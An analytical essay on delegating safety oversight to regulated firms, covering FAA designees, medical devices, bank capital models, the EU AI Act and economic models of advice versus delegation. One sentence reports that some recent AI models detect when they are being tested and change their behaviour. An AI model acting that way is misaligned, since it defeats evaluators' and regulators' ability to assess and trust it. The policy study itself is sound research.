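# The expertise gap as a reason for delegating oversight to the regulated

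## What the argument says and how delegated oversight works

Under delegated oversight, the state lets a regulated company, or someone the company pays, run tests or make findings that the state would otherwise handle itself. Governments rely on it for aircraft, medical devices and bank capital, and most testing of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) follows a similar pattern. Its defenders often point to an expertise gap, meaning that the company knows more than its regulator about how a technology works and fails.

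In American aircraft certification, for example, an engineer at a manufacturer may review the drawings and test report for a new cooling scoop on an electrical unit. On Form 8110-3 of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), she lists each document by number and revision, enters the regulations that the data meet, selects "approve these data" and signs. Her employer pays her salary and wants the approval, but the FAA's *Documenting Compliance Findings* treats her signature as an approval "on behalf of the FAA".

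A designee is a private person or organisation that the FAA authorises to make findings in its name. One type is the designated engineering representative (DER). A company DER may approve data only for their own employer, as the FAA explains in *Designated Engineering Representatives (DER)*, and has a managing specialist at the agency in the same technical discipline. The DER's approval means only that the data meet the airworthiness standards, and the company still needs separate permission to produce the part. Whole company units can also act as designees under Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), a programme the FAA created by a 2005 rule. Boeing had such a unit during certification of the 737 MAX, the airliner that crashed in 2018 and 2019.

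### The argument in four steps

The case for letting the engineer sign goes like this:

1. Testing a complex technology for safety takes deep knowledge of how it works and fails.
2. Only the company that makes the technology has that knowledge.
3. The state cannot acquire it at a reasonable cost.
4. Therefore the maker should do the testing.

Downer (2009), in *Watching the Watchmaker*, a sociological study of how the FAA certifies new aircraft, defends a demanding version of this argument. He starts with a test that sounds simple, in which engineers run a jet engine up to high speed and fire birds into it from a cannon. Because testers can't wreck an unlimited number of engines, the FAA tries to make each shot the worst plausible one. It chose a bird speed of 200 knots, roughly the speed of an airliner at take-off and landing. Critics prefer 250 knots, the maximum below 10,000 feet. The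 FAA answers that a faster bird makes the test milder, because at 200 knots the fan blade takes the heaviest slice of bird at the worst angle. The pilots' union doubts that anyone has proved this. Engineers also have to agree on the engine's most vulnerable point, which changes with the design of the blade.

Bird speed is one condition in a test of one part of the aircraft. Downer concludes that written rules cannot settle such questions and that assessors need tacit knowledge, which people gain only by working closely with a machine. His version of the third step is stronger than the argument requires, because he thinks the FAA would lack this "technical intimacy" even with infinite resources. He also quotes Charles Perrow, a sociologist of industrial accidents, who wrote that makers of high-risk technologies help to regulate themselves "if only because they alone possess sufficient technical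 knowledge to do so".

The FAA gives a more modest reason for delegating. On its page about the designee programme, it says it lacks the resources to keep up with a growing industry, and that giving designees the routine work frees its own staff for safety-critical issues and novel technologies.

An agency that is short of staff should delegate familiar work and keep novel work, whereas one that is short of knowledge will delegate the novel work first. The history that Downer collects better fits a shortage of knowledge. By 1989 an internal FAA review had found that the agency was delegating practically all the certification work on the flight management system of the Boeing 747-400, because its staff did not know the system well enough to contribute. Branches that handled advanced computer systems delegated an estimated 75 to 95 percent of test plans, while branches that handled aircraft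 structures, a less innovative field, delegated the least. Between 1980 and 1992 the number of DERs under the FAA's two main branches rose by 330 percent while certification staff rose by 31 percent, which raised the ratio from about 3 designees per FAA employee to 11, and to more than 30 in some of the most complex specialties. Lack of money could still be part of the cause, since a badly funded agency would presumably also find software engineers the hardest people to hire.

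### Four tasks that a state can delegate separately

The argument's conclusion uses "testing" too broadly. Oversight involves at least four tasks: setting the standard, running the test, judging the result against the standard, and checking whether the people who test and judge do so honestly and well. A government can delegate any of these and keep the rest.

The FAA's *Designated Engineering Representative (DER) Handbook* (2017) formally divides the work. The FAA keeps control of all requirements, policy, direction and interpretations. The manufacturer applying for approval runs the tests and must show that its design complies. The DER, who is often the manufacturer's own employee, then decides whether the data show compliance, following the same procedures as an FAA engineer. The FAA oversees the DER.

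| Field | Sets the standard | Runs the test | Judges the result | Checks the checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft certification (US) | FAA | Manufacturer | Largely designees, many on the manufacturer's payroll | FAA |
| Drug trials (US) | Congress and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Drug company and its contractors | FDA reviewers | FDA inspectors |
| Device certification (EU, higher-risk devices) | EU legislators | Manufacturer | Notified body, a private organisation that the manufacturer pays | National authorities that designate notified bodies |
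| Bank capital (banks with approved internal models) | International committee and national regulators | Bank, with its own statistical model of its risk | Bank calculates; supervisor approves the model | Supervisor |
| Frontier AI testing | Mostly the developer, through voluntary commitments | Developer, with some government and independent testers | Mostly the developer | Mostly outsiders whom the developer admits; legal duties are recent and partial |

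In every row the company runs most of the tests. The rows differ in who judges the results, which the four-step argument does not settle. Running a drug trial takes the company's chemistry, factories and money, but an FDA reviewer who could not make the drug can still judge whether patients on it did better than patients on a placebo. In aircraft certification, judging the results requires knowledge of the design, if Downer is right about tests like the bird cannon. The division of work also changes over time. Downer cites a 1993 congressional audit that put designees' share of regulatory activities at 90 to 95 percent and found the FAA giving away tasks it had traditionally reserved for itself.

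The argument runs into trouble because an agency also needs expertise to oversee companies that regulate themselves. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, surveyed American experience with audited self-regulation in its Recommendation 94-1. Effective programmes typically had an organised, expert industry with a motive to comply, clear rules that people could apply objectively, and an agency with enough expertise to audit the results. Programmes that agencies ended or never started lacked at least one of these. Michael's *Cooperative Implementation of Federal Regulations* sets similar conditions. The company's discretion must lie within its competence, and the agency must monitor closely and keep some direct surveillance and enforcement for itself. So if the expertise gap is as wide as the argument needs it to be, the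 agency lacks the expertise to audit the results, which is one of the conditions for delegation to work.

Downer answers this with a distinction from the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans, who separate the expertise needed to contribute to a field from the expertise needed to talk sensibly with those who do. On his account, FAA staff have the second kind. They cannot design a flight computer, but they can learn from conversation which engineers are careful and which teams have doubts, and choose designees accordingly. He calls this second-order regulation, in which the agency assesses the people who build aircraft rather than the aircraft themselves.

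This is a good account of how an outmatched regulator might still be useful. It rests on interviews, official recommendations and sociological theory, with no data on whether engineers with good reputations certify safer aircraft. Some of the evidence could also count against Downer's argument. A 2004 audit found that 43 percent of a sample of 90 FAA certification engineers had received little or no technical training that directly supported certification, while many had taken courses in supervision and management. Downer reads this as an agency investing in judging people, but it could equally describe an agency that was losing the ability to discuss technical work with the engineers it oversees.

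### Principals, agents and capture

Economists call someone who delegates a task the principal and whoever carries it out the agent. Delegation goes wrong when the agent knows more than the principal and wants something different. In delegated oversight, the state is the principal and the company, or its designee, is the agent. The engineer with the cooling scoop is an agent of both the FAA and the employer who pays her. The conflict of interest is the gap between the outcome the company prefers and the one the regulator prefers.

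Capture is a regulator's drift towards the views or interests of the industry it oversees. Lawyers and economists at the University of Chicago developed the idea in the 1970s. One explanation for capture is that the regulator depends on the industry for information. Delegation does not always lead to capture, since a regulator can delegate heavily and still reject bad work, and a regulator that runs every test itself can still be captured. But a regulator that learns about a technology only from the company will find it hard to notice its own drift.

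Defenders of the designee system reply that the conflict of interest is small in aviation because crashes ruin manufacturers. Their best example is the DC-10. After a string of accidents in the 1970s and 1980s, TWA took out full-page advertisements stressing that it owned none, airlines cancelled their options, and the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, eventually had to merge with Boeing. Successive official inquiries accepted this reasoning. Downer finds it credible but incomplete. A manufacturer stakes the company on each new design, so market pressure can affect how much risk it accepts, and if there were really no conflict of interest, it would be hard to explain why certification is needed. The argument is also weaker outside aviation, which Perrow thought "uniquely favored" because its victims are visible, immediate and sometimes influential. A company has much less incentive to prevent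 harm that comes slowly or that its victims cannot trace to a product.

### Four gaps, each with its own remedy

People who argue from the expertise gap usually treat several different problems as one. A regulator may lack knowledge, access, or staff and money, or the technology may be so opaque that nobody, including its maker, can fully explain or predict what it does. Each problem calls for a different remedy, and only a lack of knowledge fits the argument as it is usually stated.

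The sociologist Jenna Burrell drew a similar distinction in a 2016 article on machine-learning algorithms, programs that derive their own rules from data. John Danaher summarises the article in *What's happening inside the black box?* (2016), on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions. An algorithm may be opaque because its owner keeps it secret, because the observer lacks the technical skill to read it, or because its workings do not match the way humans reason. Burrell was mainly concerned with the people whom algorithms classify, but the three forms of opacity apply fairly well to regulators. Secrecy is a gap in access, and technical illiteracy is a gap in knowledge. Her list leaves out shortages of staff and money, which matter to an agency with thousands of products to examine.

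If the regulator lacks knowledge, the remedy is hiring and training. Downer replies that an engineer in a government office can't know a system as intimately as one on the design team, and he may well be right about the newest systems. But the FAA scarcely tried to close the gap. It set up a programme of in-house specialists in fields such as advanced avionics and materials and identified 23 areas where it needed one, but the programme had authority for only 11 posts and had filled 8. The claim that the state cannot acquire the knowledge is hard to assess when it has hired so few specialists.

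**Access.** The access gap is the difference in what each side can see, such as data, designs, internal systems and staff, whatever its skill. The gap is almost entirely one of access in the case of COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. According to Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, any reviewer with statistical training could assess COMPAS, but trade-secret protection prevents it. Legal powers to demand documents, enter premises and question staff would help here, while more experts would not.

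Danaher considers secrecy the easiest form of opacity to fix, because people created it and can undo it, whereas *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) treats it as the hardest to fix and suggests that explanation tools can ease the other two. The difficulty depends largely on who wants the information, since a regulator with statutory powers has much more leverage over a trade secret than a defendant does. Companies have real reasons for secrecy, including the risk that people will game a system they understand. But in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) warn that these reasons can also cover self-serving behaviour, and they propose staged or partial disclosure, or disclosure through an intermediary, instead of all-or-nothing disclosure. In AI, the newest version of this remedy is the embedded evaluator, an outside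 assessor who works inside a company with access to some or all of what its employees can see.

Some agencies lack only the staff or money to check everything. Downer gives the example of health inspectors in a footnote. They cannot visit every burger restaurant, but they can competently inspect any one of them, so they check a sample and the rest have reason to follow the rules. An agency in that position needs a larger budget or fees from industry, and it can delegate fairly safely in the meantime because it can redo any piece of the work. Downer argues that the FAA isn't in that position.

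Research is the main remedy for opacity in AI systems, and hiring, legal powers and money help only so far as they support that research. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) refines Burrell by noting that a person may be competent to understand a model in principle and still fail in practice, because it has too many connections for a human to examine. *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw* (2025) gives the example of a program that looks for lung abnormalities in chest X-rays. Its developers cannot interpret its internal logic, so engineers monitor it for drift, and the hospital restricts its autonomous use and documents each diagnosis. Opacity is also partly a design choice. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* points out that simpler, interpretable models exist, though many researchers have regarded them as less powerful, so a regulator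 could in some settings insist on them and accept any loss of performance.

Rost applies Burrell's scheme to six ways of governing AI and finds that disclosure becomes less effective towards the frontier, the most capable general-purpose models. Some recent models detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour, and full access to a model's weights (the numbers set during training) and training logs does not solve this. Rost made all the ratings alone and concedes that six cases cannot separate the effects of more capable systems from those of weaker institutions, so his ordering of the six is a hypothesis.

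The X-ray program example weakens the second step of the argument, the claim that the maker has the knowledge. If the maker does not understand the product either, delegation no longer assigns the test to someone who does. The developer may still be the best-placed tester because it has the model, the computers, the staff and months of familiarity with the system's behavior. But apart from the familiarity, these advantages come from access and money, and a legislature can change who has those.

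## The reasons officials gave for delegating

When officials hand tests or findings to companies, they usually argue that the companies know more, that the agency has too few staff, or that delegation is faster. They often give two of these reasons in the same sentence. Only the claim about knowledge supports the four-step argument, because a company can work faster than a government office without knowing anything the office doesn't.

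### Aviation from 1926 to 2005

The US *Air Commerce Act of 1926* required the Secretary of Commerce to rate aircraft for airworthiness. He could demand full details of a design and its calculations, and he could accept reports from "properly qualified persons employed by the manufacturers". Congress therefore allowed reliance on a manufacturer's own staff from the start of federal aircraft rating, before any federal agency had fallen behind the industry. The account of later steps draws mostly on a chronology published by the FAA and the preamble to its 2005 rule.

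| Year | Step | Reason officials gave |
|---|---|---|
| 1927 | Government appoints 50 doctors to examine pilots | None in the chronology |
| 1940 | First engineering representatives, manufacturing inspectors and pilot examiners | None specific to the year |
| 1950 | Congress expressly authorises delegation to private persons | None in the section itself; the FAA later cited private-sector expertise |
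| 1956 | Makers of small aircraft, engines and propellers may certify as organisations | Limited resources; makers' experience and knowledge |
| 1958 | Section 314 of the Federal Aviation Act gives the new FAA the same power | In 1973 the FAA's head cited the private sector's technical capabilities |
| 1965 | Repair stations and airlines may approve modifications | Fewer delays |
| 1983 | Private representatives take on more airworthiness certification | Speed, lower cost, and FAA staff free for other safety work |
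| 2005 | ODA replaces the earlier schemes for organisations | Industry growth beyond the FAA's resources; efficiency |

The expertise gap can't explain why officials delegated pilots' medical examinations to doctors. Doctors don't have the inside knowledge of pilots that manufacturers have of their aircraft, and the government could have hired its own doctors. A shortage of staff doesn't always lead to delegation. According to the FAA history *First Type Certificate*, the federal Aeronautics Branch was short of money and staff in 1927. It published a handbook of minimum engineering standards, which made designs quicker to check, and its own engineers continued to examine the blueprints.

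Congress (1950) let officials delegate both the testing required for a certificate and the issuing of it. Officials could cancel a delegation at any time for any reason, and anyone affected by a designee's decision could ask the government to reconsider it. The FAA's chronology gives one reason for the law: the agency was "clearly in need of private sector expertise to keep pace" with a growing industry. But the FAA was not created until 1958, so this wording dates from at least eight years after the law. It also combines two reasons, since an agency that can't keep pace with growth may need more staff rather than more expertise.

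Officials gave both reasons again for the 1956 scheme. The FAA (2005) explains in its preamble to the ODA rule that the scheme supplemented the agency's limited resources and drew on the "experience and knowledge inherent in a manufacturer's organization". But the scheme covered only small aircraft and their parts, where government engineers probably had the least to learn from manufacturers.

*Admissibility and Effect of Government Approval and Certification of Aircraft* (Kreindler, 1962), a lawyer's account of certification at the time, describes how the FAA divided the work with manufacturers. Makers of aircraft under 12,500 pounds could do much of the certification themselves, but the FAA verified unconventional designs and features that mattered greatly to safety. For the Lockheed Electra, a large new airliner, Lockheed's designees ran many of the tests and analyses. Government staff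 witnessed every major test, ran many of their own and spent about 19,000 engineering hours on the project. Officials delegated familiar work and kept novel work, a pattern that had reversed in advanced electronics by the time of the Boeing 747-400. Even so, two Electras broke up in flight in 1959 and 1960, apparently because of their design.

The U.S. Supreme Court cited both staff shortages and expertise in a 1984 case over a Boeing 707 that caught fire on its way to Paris in 1973. The Court reasoned that Congress had allowed delegation because the FAA, with fewer than 400 engineers, "obviously cannot complete this elaborate compliance review process alone". It then noted that designees usually work for the manufacturer and know the design in detail from their daily work. On this reading, the FAA delegates because it lacks staff, and it chooses designees for their knowledge.

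At a 1973 hearing, Congressman Jack Brooks said of the arrangement that "it appears the regulated are regulating themselves". The FAA's head replied that using the private sector's technical capabilities was a practical necessity. The chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, thought the problems he had seen came from how the FAA ran the programme, not from the idea behind it. The strongest official statement that industry knew more came from a 1980 National Academy of Sciences study. It found that the competence of FAA certification staff lagged far behind that of the industry's engineers, according to GAO's *Aircraft Certification* (1993), a report by Congress's auditors. The auditors criticised the FAA for failing to give its staff the training and expert help to catch up, and did not treat the gap as a reason to delegate.

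The FAA defended the 2005 ODA rule almost entirely by citing resources and speed. It argued that industry's needs were growing faster than the agency's budget and that its certification work had increased fivefold in 50 years. Of the 36 parties that commented, 11 generally supported the rule and 14 generally opposed it. More than one urged the agency to hire inspectors instead. The FAA answered that the programme used no money that could have paid for inspectors, and that it would increase the tasks organisations could do without increasing the number of designees. Another commenter feared that overseeing a company's systems, rather than its individual engineers, would weaken technical oversight. The FAA disagreed, saying the change would free its staff for more critical work. It also asserted that approvals by delegated organisations were as good as its own, but gave no figures.

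When a commenter complained about cost, the FAA replied that nobody had to use an ODA holder, because the agency would still do approvals itself on request. An agency that makes this offer can say it is busy, but it can hardly say it doesn't know how to do the work. The FAA's current page on designees, which cites limited resources, is consistent with the offer, but the chronology's appeal to private expertise is not.

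A year before the rule, GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2004) reported that designees did more than 90 percent of the FAA's certification work. The FAA said delegation let its staff concentrate on the most critical areas, and GAO's panel of 62 aviation experts, which included designees and FAA inspectors and engineers, agreed. GAO also listed access to outside expertise, speed and the designees' spread across the country as benefits. It found no systematic safety problems, but the FAA had evaluated only 6 of its 18 designee programmes in seven years, so the agency had limited means of finding any.

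### Medical devices, banks and AI

In the Food and Drug Administration Modernization Act of 1997, Congress told the FDA to accredit private organisations to review applications for many low- and moderate-risk medical devices. The manufacturer chooses and pays the reviewer, which sends a recommendation to the FDA for a final decision. The FDA hoped to free its own reviewers for riskier devices and to give manufacturers a quicker answer. Neither reason depends on outsiders knowing more than the agency. Congress also barred manufacturers from owning or controlling the reviewers, and it excluded the highest-risk devices, permanent implants and life-sustaining devices from the programme. These limits suggest that Congress did not think only the maker could judge a device.

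Bank supervisors came closest to making the expertise argument. In 1993 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where national supervisors agree on international capital standards, proposed a standard formula for market risk, the risk of losses when prices move. Banks objected that the formula was cruder than the techniques they already used, gave them no reward for improving those techniques, and would force them to run two systems side by side. In its 1996 market-risk amendment, the Committee let banks use their own models to calculate their capital requirements for market risk, provided that supervisors approved and the banks met certain conditions. Its 2004 framework, Basel II, extended the use of banks' own estimates to credit risk, the risk that borrowers won't repay.

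The Committee argued that delegation would make capital track risk more closely and give banks an incentive to manage risk better. It relied on banks' knowledge of their own portfolios, but it did not argue that supervisors were unable to judge a model, and approval depended on their ability to do so.

When the European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021, it wanted most providers of high-risk systems to assess their own compliance if the systems were not part of products already under safety rules. Software that ranks job applicants is one example. The Commission argued in its explanatory memorandum that regulation was at an early stage, that the sector was changing quickly and that expertise in auditing AI was only beginning to accumulate. In recital 125 of the final Act, legislators justified limiting outside assessment "at least in an initial phase" by citing the current experience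 of professional certifiers in product safety and the different nature of AI's risks. The main exception was biometric systems, such as remote facial recognition, but even their providers may assess themselves if they fully apply official technical standards.

The Commission argued that outside auditors lacked expertise, but this does not show that providers had it. Assessment by the provider is cheaper and quicker to set up, but if nobody is yet good at auditing these systems, it may not be more accurate. To make up for this, the Commission relied partly on stronger enforcement after a system reaches the market, which shifts the need for expertise to the enforcement authorities.

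Officials in the four fields also differed over how long delegation should last:

- **Aviation:** the FAA can revoke any single delegation at will, but its power to delegate has no expiry date.
- **Medical devices:** Congress wrote an expiry clause into the 1997 law and has since extended the programme several times.
- **Banking:** the Basel Committee presented internal models as progress. In 2004 it expected to go further towards banks' own credit-risk models once it had dealt with concerns about reliability and comparability.
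- **AI:** EU legislators described self-assessment as a starting point. They gave the Commission power to require outside assessment for more high-risk systems, taking into account whether notified bodies have the capacity for it.

The AI Act came with the clearest promise that the arrangement would be temporary. The device programme gives reason for caution about such promises, because Congress renewed it each time it was due to lapse.

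### The FAA's own staff dispute the reasons

*Aircraft Certification "Transformation" Pre-Decisional Involvement Report* (2017), by PASS, NATCA and AFSCME, the unions that represented the FAA's certification staff, opposed a plan to cut direct work on compliance from about 40 percent of certification resources to 15 percent and to rely more on company findings and later audits. When the unions asked why, managers cited pressure from Congress, industry complaints that the FAA was slowing projects down, and a lack of resources. The unions tried to check the claim that the FAA was short of staff, which is easier to check than a claim about knowledge.

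The unions replied that the number of certification projects had been flat for more than a decade while the service's headcount had risen. Forecasts of a growing workload came from industry marketing projections, and an industry committee that recommended more delegation had only one FAA representative. The committee attributed the flat numbers to companies holding back applications because the FAA made projects queue, which the unions called unsupported. But the number of projects is a poor measure of workload, since modern aircraft take more specialised review than older ones. The unions also had members' jobs to protect. Their figures weaken the claim of a growing workload but don't show that the FAA had enough engineers.

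Their best evidence concerns the lithium-ion batteries of the Boeing 787. At the first meeting with Boeing, an FAA specialist said the battery needed a fireproof enclosure that vented outside the aircraft. Boeing objected to the weight, the cost and the effect on its schedule. FAA engineers then wrote special conditions that forbade smoke or electrolyte from escaping into the pressurised part of the aircraft, expecting that Boeing would need an enclosure to meet them. The FAA delegated to Boeing the job of finding whether the design met the conditions. Boeing's representative wrongly assumed that the battery could not vent and accepted the design without an enclosure. In January 2013, after batteries failed and burned, the FAA grounded the fleet.

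On this account, the FAA had the relevant knowledge and delegated anyway. Boeing's knowledge was partly second-hand because it had contracted out whole systems, and the unions argue that its engineers understood the details much less well than they had on earlier aircraft. According to a Seattle Times report that the unions attached, the French company Thales, which designed the battery system, had never certified a lithium-ion battery and relied on the Japanese manufacturer GS Yuasa. The FAA's certifiers visited neither company.

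The unions also argued that delegation causes the expertise gap it is meant to solve. FAA engineers usually start in certification offices, learn by reviewing real designs, and later move into jobs writing policy. If companies do the reviewing, future policy staff will have learned less. The unions reported that the managers planning the change could not say how engineers would stay competent. They suggested a large training programme and rotation between jobs, so they did not regard the loss as inevitable.

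The EU faces a similar risk. If providers assess most high-risk AI systems themselves, outside auditors will have fewer systems to learn on, and officials can keep citing the auditors' inexperience to justify self-assessment. Auditors will still gain some experience, because notified bodies assess AI in products such as medical devices where the product rules already require it.

### Justifications and causes

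An agency's official reasons show what it was willing to defend in public, but they may not be what led it to act. The FAA's shortage of staff, for example, was partly a decision by Congress. According to the Congressional Research Service briefing *Delegation of Federal Aviation Administration Certification Authorities to Aviation Manufacturers* (2019), the FAA asked in 2007 for the power to charge fees for certification, as other agencies do for reviewing drugs and medical devices. Congress never granted it, and the FAA continued to rely on delegation.

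In aviation and banking, the regulated companies had also asked for the change. An advisory committee that included manufacturers drafted recommendations for the ODA rule, and General Electric's engine business was pleased that the FAA had kept to the spirit of those recommendations. Banks had pressed the Basel Committee to accept their models. The official reasons may still be true, but industry pressure could have produced much the same documents as a real shortage of staff or knowledge.

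Agencies also seldom have to prove their reasons. In the 707 case, the Supreme Court ruled that people harmed by a crash could not sue the government over the FAA's decision to spot-check manufacturers' work, because Congress had left that choice to the agency. Survivors and bereaved families therefore could not use a damages suit to make the FAA prove that it lacked the engineers to check more.

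## Formal models of relying on a better-informed party

Officials who delegated seldom had to show that relying on the company worked better than the alternatives. Since the early 1980s, economists have studied that comparison with small mathematical models in which one party has information, another makes the decision, and their goals differ slightly. The models don't measure how wide the expertise gap is in aircraft or banking, but they show what else a regulator needs to know before treating the gap as a reason to delegate.

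### Advice from an interested expert

Suppose a regulator must set a limit on how hard a machine may run. The correct limit lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only the company knows it. A limit that is too low wastes useful capacity and one that is too high gets people hurt, so the regulator's loss is the square of the distance between the limit it sets and the correct one. The company earns more when the machine runs harder, so it wants a limit higher than the correct one by an amount b, which measures the conflict of interest.

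A regulator with no other information does best by choosing 0.5. Its error can be as large as 0.5, and its average squared error is 1/12, or about 0.083.

The regulator could also ask the company. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed what happens when the better-informed party can send any message it likes and the other then decides. The company can't credibly report the exact answer. Suppose it wants a limit 0.1 above the correct one (b = 0.1). If the regulator believed exact reports, a company that knew the correct limit was 0.4 would report 0.5. The regulator would learn to subtract 0.1, the company would add more, and the reports would become uninformative. Crawford and Sobel showed that, in equilibrium (where neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone), the company in effect reveals only a range in which the answer lies. Kono and Kandori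 (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist and repaired them, so the theorem stands.

At b = 0.1 the company can credibly say only "low" or "high", meaning that the correct limit is below or above 0.3. The regulator sets a limit of 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high", the midpoints of the two ranges. A company whose correct limit is exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is halfway between 0.15 and 0.65, so it has no preference between the two messages. It prefers to say "low" if its correct limit is below 0.3 and "high" if it is above, so it has no reason to mislead. The regulator's average loss is 0.031, well under what it would be without the company's message.

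The company can't give finer advice at this level of conflict, because each range has to be wider than the one below it by 4b, here 0.4, and three such ranges don't fit between 0 and 1. More ranges fit as the two sides' interests converge, which is why Crawford and Sobel found that advice then becomes more informative. Once b reaches 0.25, even two ranges don't fit, and the company's advice is worthless.

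### Handing over the decision

Instead of asking for advice, the regulator could let the company set the limit. The company would always choose the correct limit plus b, so the regulator's loss would be b². When b is 0.1, that loss is 0.010, a third of the loss under the best advice. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein 2002) shows that a principal does better to hand control to a better-informed agent than to ask for advice, as long as the conflict between them isn't too large relative to the principal's uncertainty.

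Delegation does better than advice because a company that makes the decision uses everything it knows, so the regulator loses only from the company's bias. A company that gives advice has to be vague to be believed, so the regulator loses information. Delegation's relative advantage grows as the bias b shrinks. At b = 0.01, the regulator's loss is 0.0001 under delegation and about 0.0033 under the best advice, more than thirty times as much.

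When b is 0.3, however, delegation gives the regulator a loss of 0.090, and it would do better to ignore the company and guess. The two options give equal losses when b is about 0.289. In this model, the four-step argument for delegation therefore also needs the premise that the company's interests are close to the public's. Its defenders often leave that premise unstated, but for aviation they supply it when they say that crashes ruin manufacturers.

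A regulator can improve on complete delegation by setting a ceiling. Liang's *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* uses the same set-up and finds that the best ceiling is 1 − b. When the company wants to exceed this ceiling, the correct limit must lie between 1 − 2b and 1, a range whose midpoint is 1 − b. The ceiling lowers the regulator's loss from b² to b²(1 − 4b/3), which is 0.009 at b = 0.1 and 0.054 at b = 0.3. So a company that shouldn't have complete discretion may still be worth trusting within limits. A ceiling also helps when the regulator misjudges the company. If the regulator believes b is 0.1 when it is really 0.3, a ceiling of 0.9 holds the loss to about 0.063, compared with 0.090 under complete delegation.

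No other rule the regulator could commit to in advance does better in this setting, a result Liang takes from Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009). Goltsman and colleagues also studied neutral arbitrators, whose recommendations bind both sides, and neutral mediators, whose recommendations do not. Both should filter what the informed party tells them, and the mediator should also add some random noise. Mediation improves on direct talks only when the conflict is large enough. For oversight, this means a neutral body with no information of its own cannot do better than a well-chosen ceiling. To do better, it would have to test something or change what the company wants.

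Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually leaves the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme. A company that fears a veto will shift its proposals towards what the regulator is likely to accept, so some of its knowledge again goes unused. Complete delegation raises the same problem. The regulator can work out the correct limit by subtracting b from the company's choice, so it will be tempted to correct that choice, and once the company expects a correction, its choice serves only as advice.

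The FAA's power to cancel a delegation is a safeguard of this kind, protecting against careless or dishonest designees. The model leaves out such designees, so it captures the drawbacks of second-guessing but little of the benefit.

### A regulator with its own test

So far the regulator has had no way to find anything out for itself. The extensions below are simple arithmetic on the same case and are not drawn from any other source.

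Suppose the regulator can run a test whose results scatter around the correct limit with variance s², so that s is roughly the size of a typical error. If it adopts the test result, it loses s² on average, which is less than it loses under complete delegation whenever s is below the company's bias, b. The regulator can therefore do better by setting the limit itself even if it knows less than the company. To beat delegation with the best ceiling, the test has to be more accurate, with s below about 0.093 when b is 0.1 and below 0.232 when b is 0.3.

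Doubling the range of possible answers, from [0, 1] to [0, 2], represents a technology less familiar to the regulator.

| What the regulator does | b = 0.1 | b = 0.3 | b = 0.1, range doubled | b = 0.3, range doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decides in ignorance | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Makes the best use of advice | 0.031 | 0.083 | 0.064 | 0.173 |
| Delegates completely | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.090 |
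| Delegates with the best ceiling | 0.009 | 0.054 | 0.009 | 0.072 |
| Adopts its own test result (s = 0.2) | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.040 |

The loss from ignorance quadruples to 0.333, while the loss from complete delegation doesn't change. Delegation at b = 0.3, which had been slightly worse than guessing, is now far better. This formalizes the claim that harder technology makes delegation unavoidable, and it holds as long as the only alternatives are guessing and asking the better-informed party.

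But the last row doesn't change either. A wider range of possible answers makes delegation look better compared with ignorance, but not compared with an independent test, unless the technology also makes the test less accurate. A wider range needn't come with a less accurate test. The error in a drug trial, for example, depends mainly on how many patients take part and how much they vary, and hardly at all on how difficult the drug was to invent. But if Downer is right about tests like the bird cannon, s would rise with complexity. We can't tell from the model which fields are like the drug trial and which are like the bird cannon.

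Suppose next that the company doesn't know the whole answer either, because part of the correct limit depends on something neither side can see. If this adds a variance of 0.05, the expected loss at b = 0.1 is 0.060 from delegating and 0.133 from guessing. Both losses have risen by the same amount, so delegation's advantage is still 0.073, but its loss is now nearly half that of guessing, up from about an eighth. Uncertainty that the company shares gives the regulator no reason to delegate. This matters most for frontier AI, whose developers do not fully understand their own models.

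Shared uncertainty can even be a reason for the regulator to run its own test, since a test on the finished product may pick up what the company's theory missed. The company could run the same test, but if both can run it equally well and neither knows anything more, the expected loss is b² + s² when the company chooses and s² when the regulator does. The company then has no advantage in accuracy, though it may still be able to test more cheaply or sooner.

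Better information can also leave the party relying on it worse off. In Kolotilin (2011), a sender decides in advance how to disclose what she will learn, and a receiver with some private information chooses between two actions. The receiver sometimes does worse when his private information is more precise, because the sender changes what she discloses. A regulator that relies only on its own test can't lose more than s² this way. The risk is to regulators that combine a modest test of their own with evidence the company has selected.

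### Yes-or-no approvals and layers of management

Certification usually ends in a yes or a no, whereas the standard model lets the regulator choose any point on a scale. For decisions to accept or reject a project, *Accept or Reject* finds that an uninformed principal gets the same result from taking advice as from delegating, provided the agent's bias is small. The agent recommends the good projects and as many of the poor ones as the principal will tolerate. The more biased the agent, the more bad projects are accepted. A principal with some information of its own does better to keep the decision and listen to the agent's advice.

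This removes much of the advantage that Dessein found for delegation. If an aircraft regulator could get the same approvals by keeping the decision and hearing the company's recommendation, the expertise gap would justify listening to the company's engineers without giving them the power to sign. But the result depends on how the model sets up gains and losses, and a certification project involves many graded choices, such as how strong a part must be, before the final yes or no.

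In Liang's model, the minister can reach the informed junior official only through a senior one, who has preferences of his own. She can still get the best result if the senior's preferences lie between hers and the junior's. If the senior is more biased than the junior, he forbids some low choices that the junior would rightly have made. With a junior biased by 0.1 and a senior biased by 0.2, Liang's formula gives the minister a loss of about 0.015, compared with 0.009 when she deals with the junior directly. If the two officials are biased in opposite directions, she may do better to keep the decision and take advice through the senior, which reverses Dessein's ranking.

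The set-up resembles an ODA unit, in which the FAA deals with an organisation and company managers stand between the FAA and the engineers who know the design. Liang's result implies that it matters a great deal whether those managers care more about the company's interests than the engineers do.

### An agency that learns only by watching

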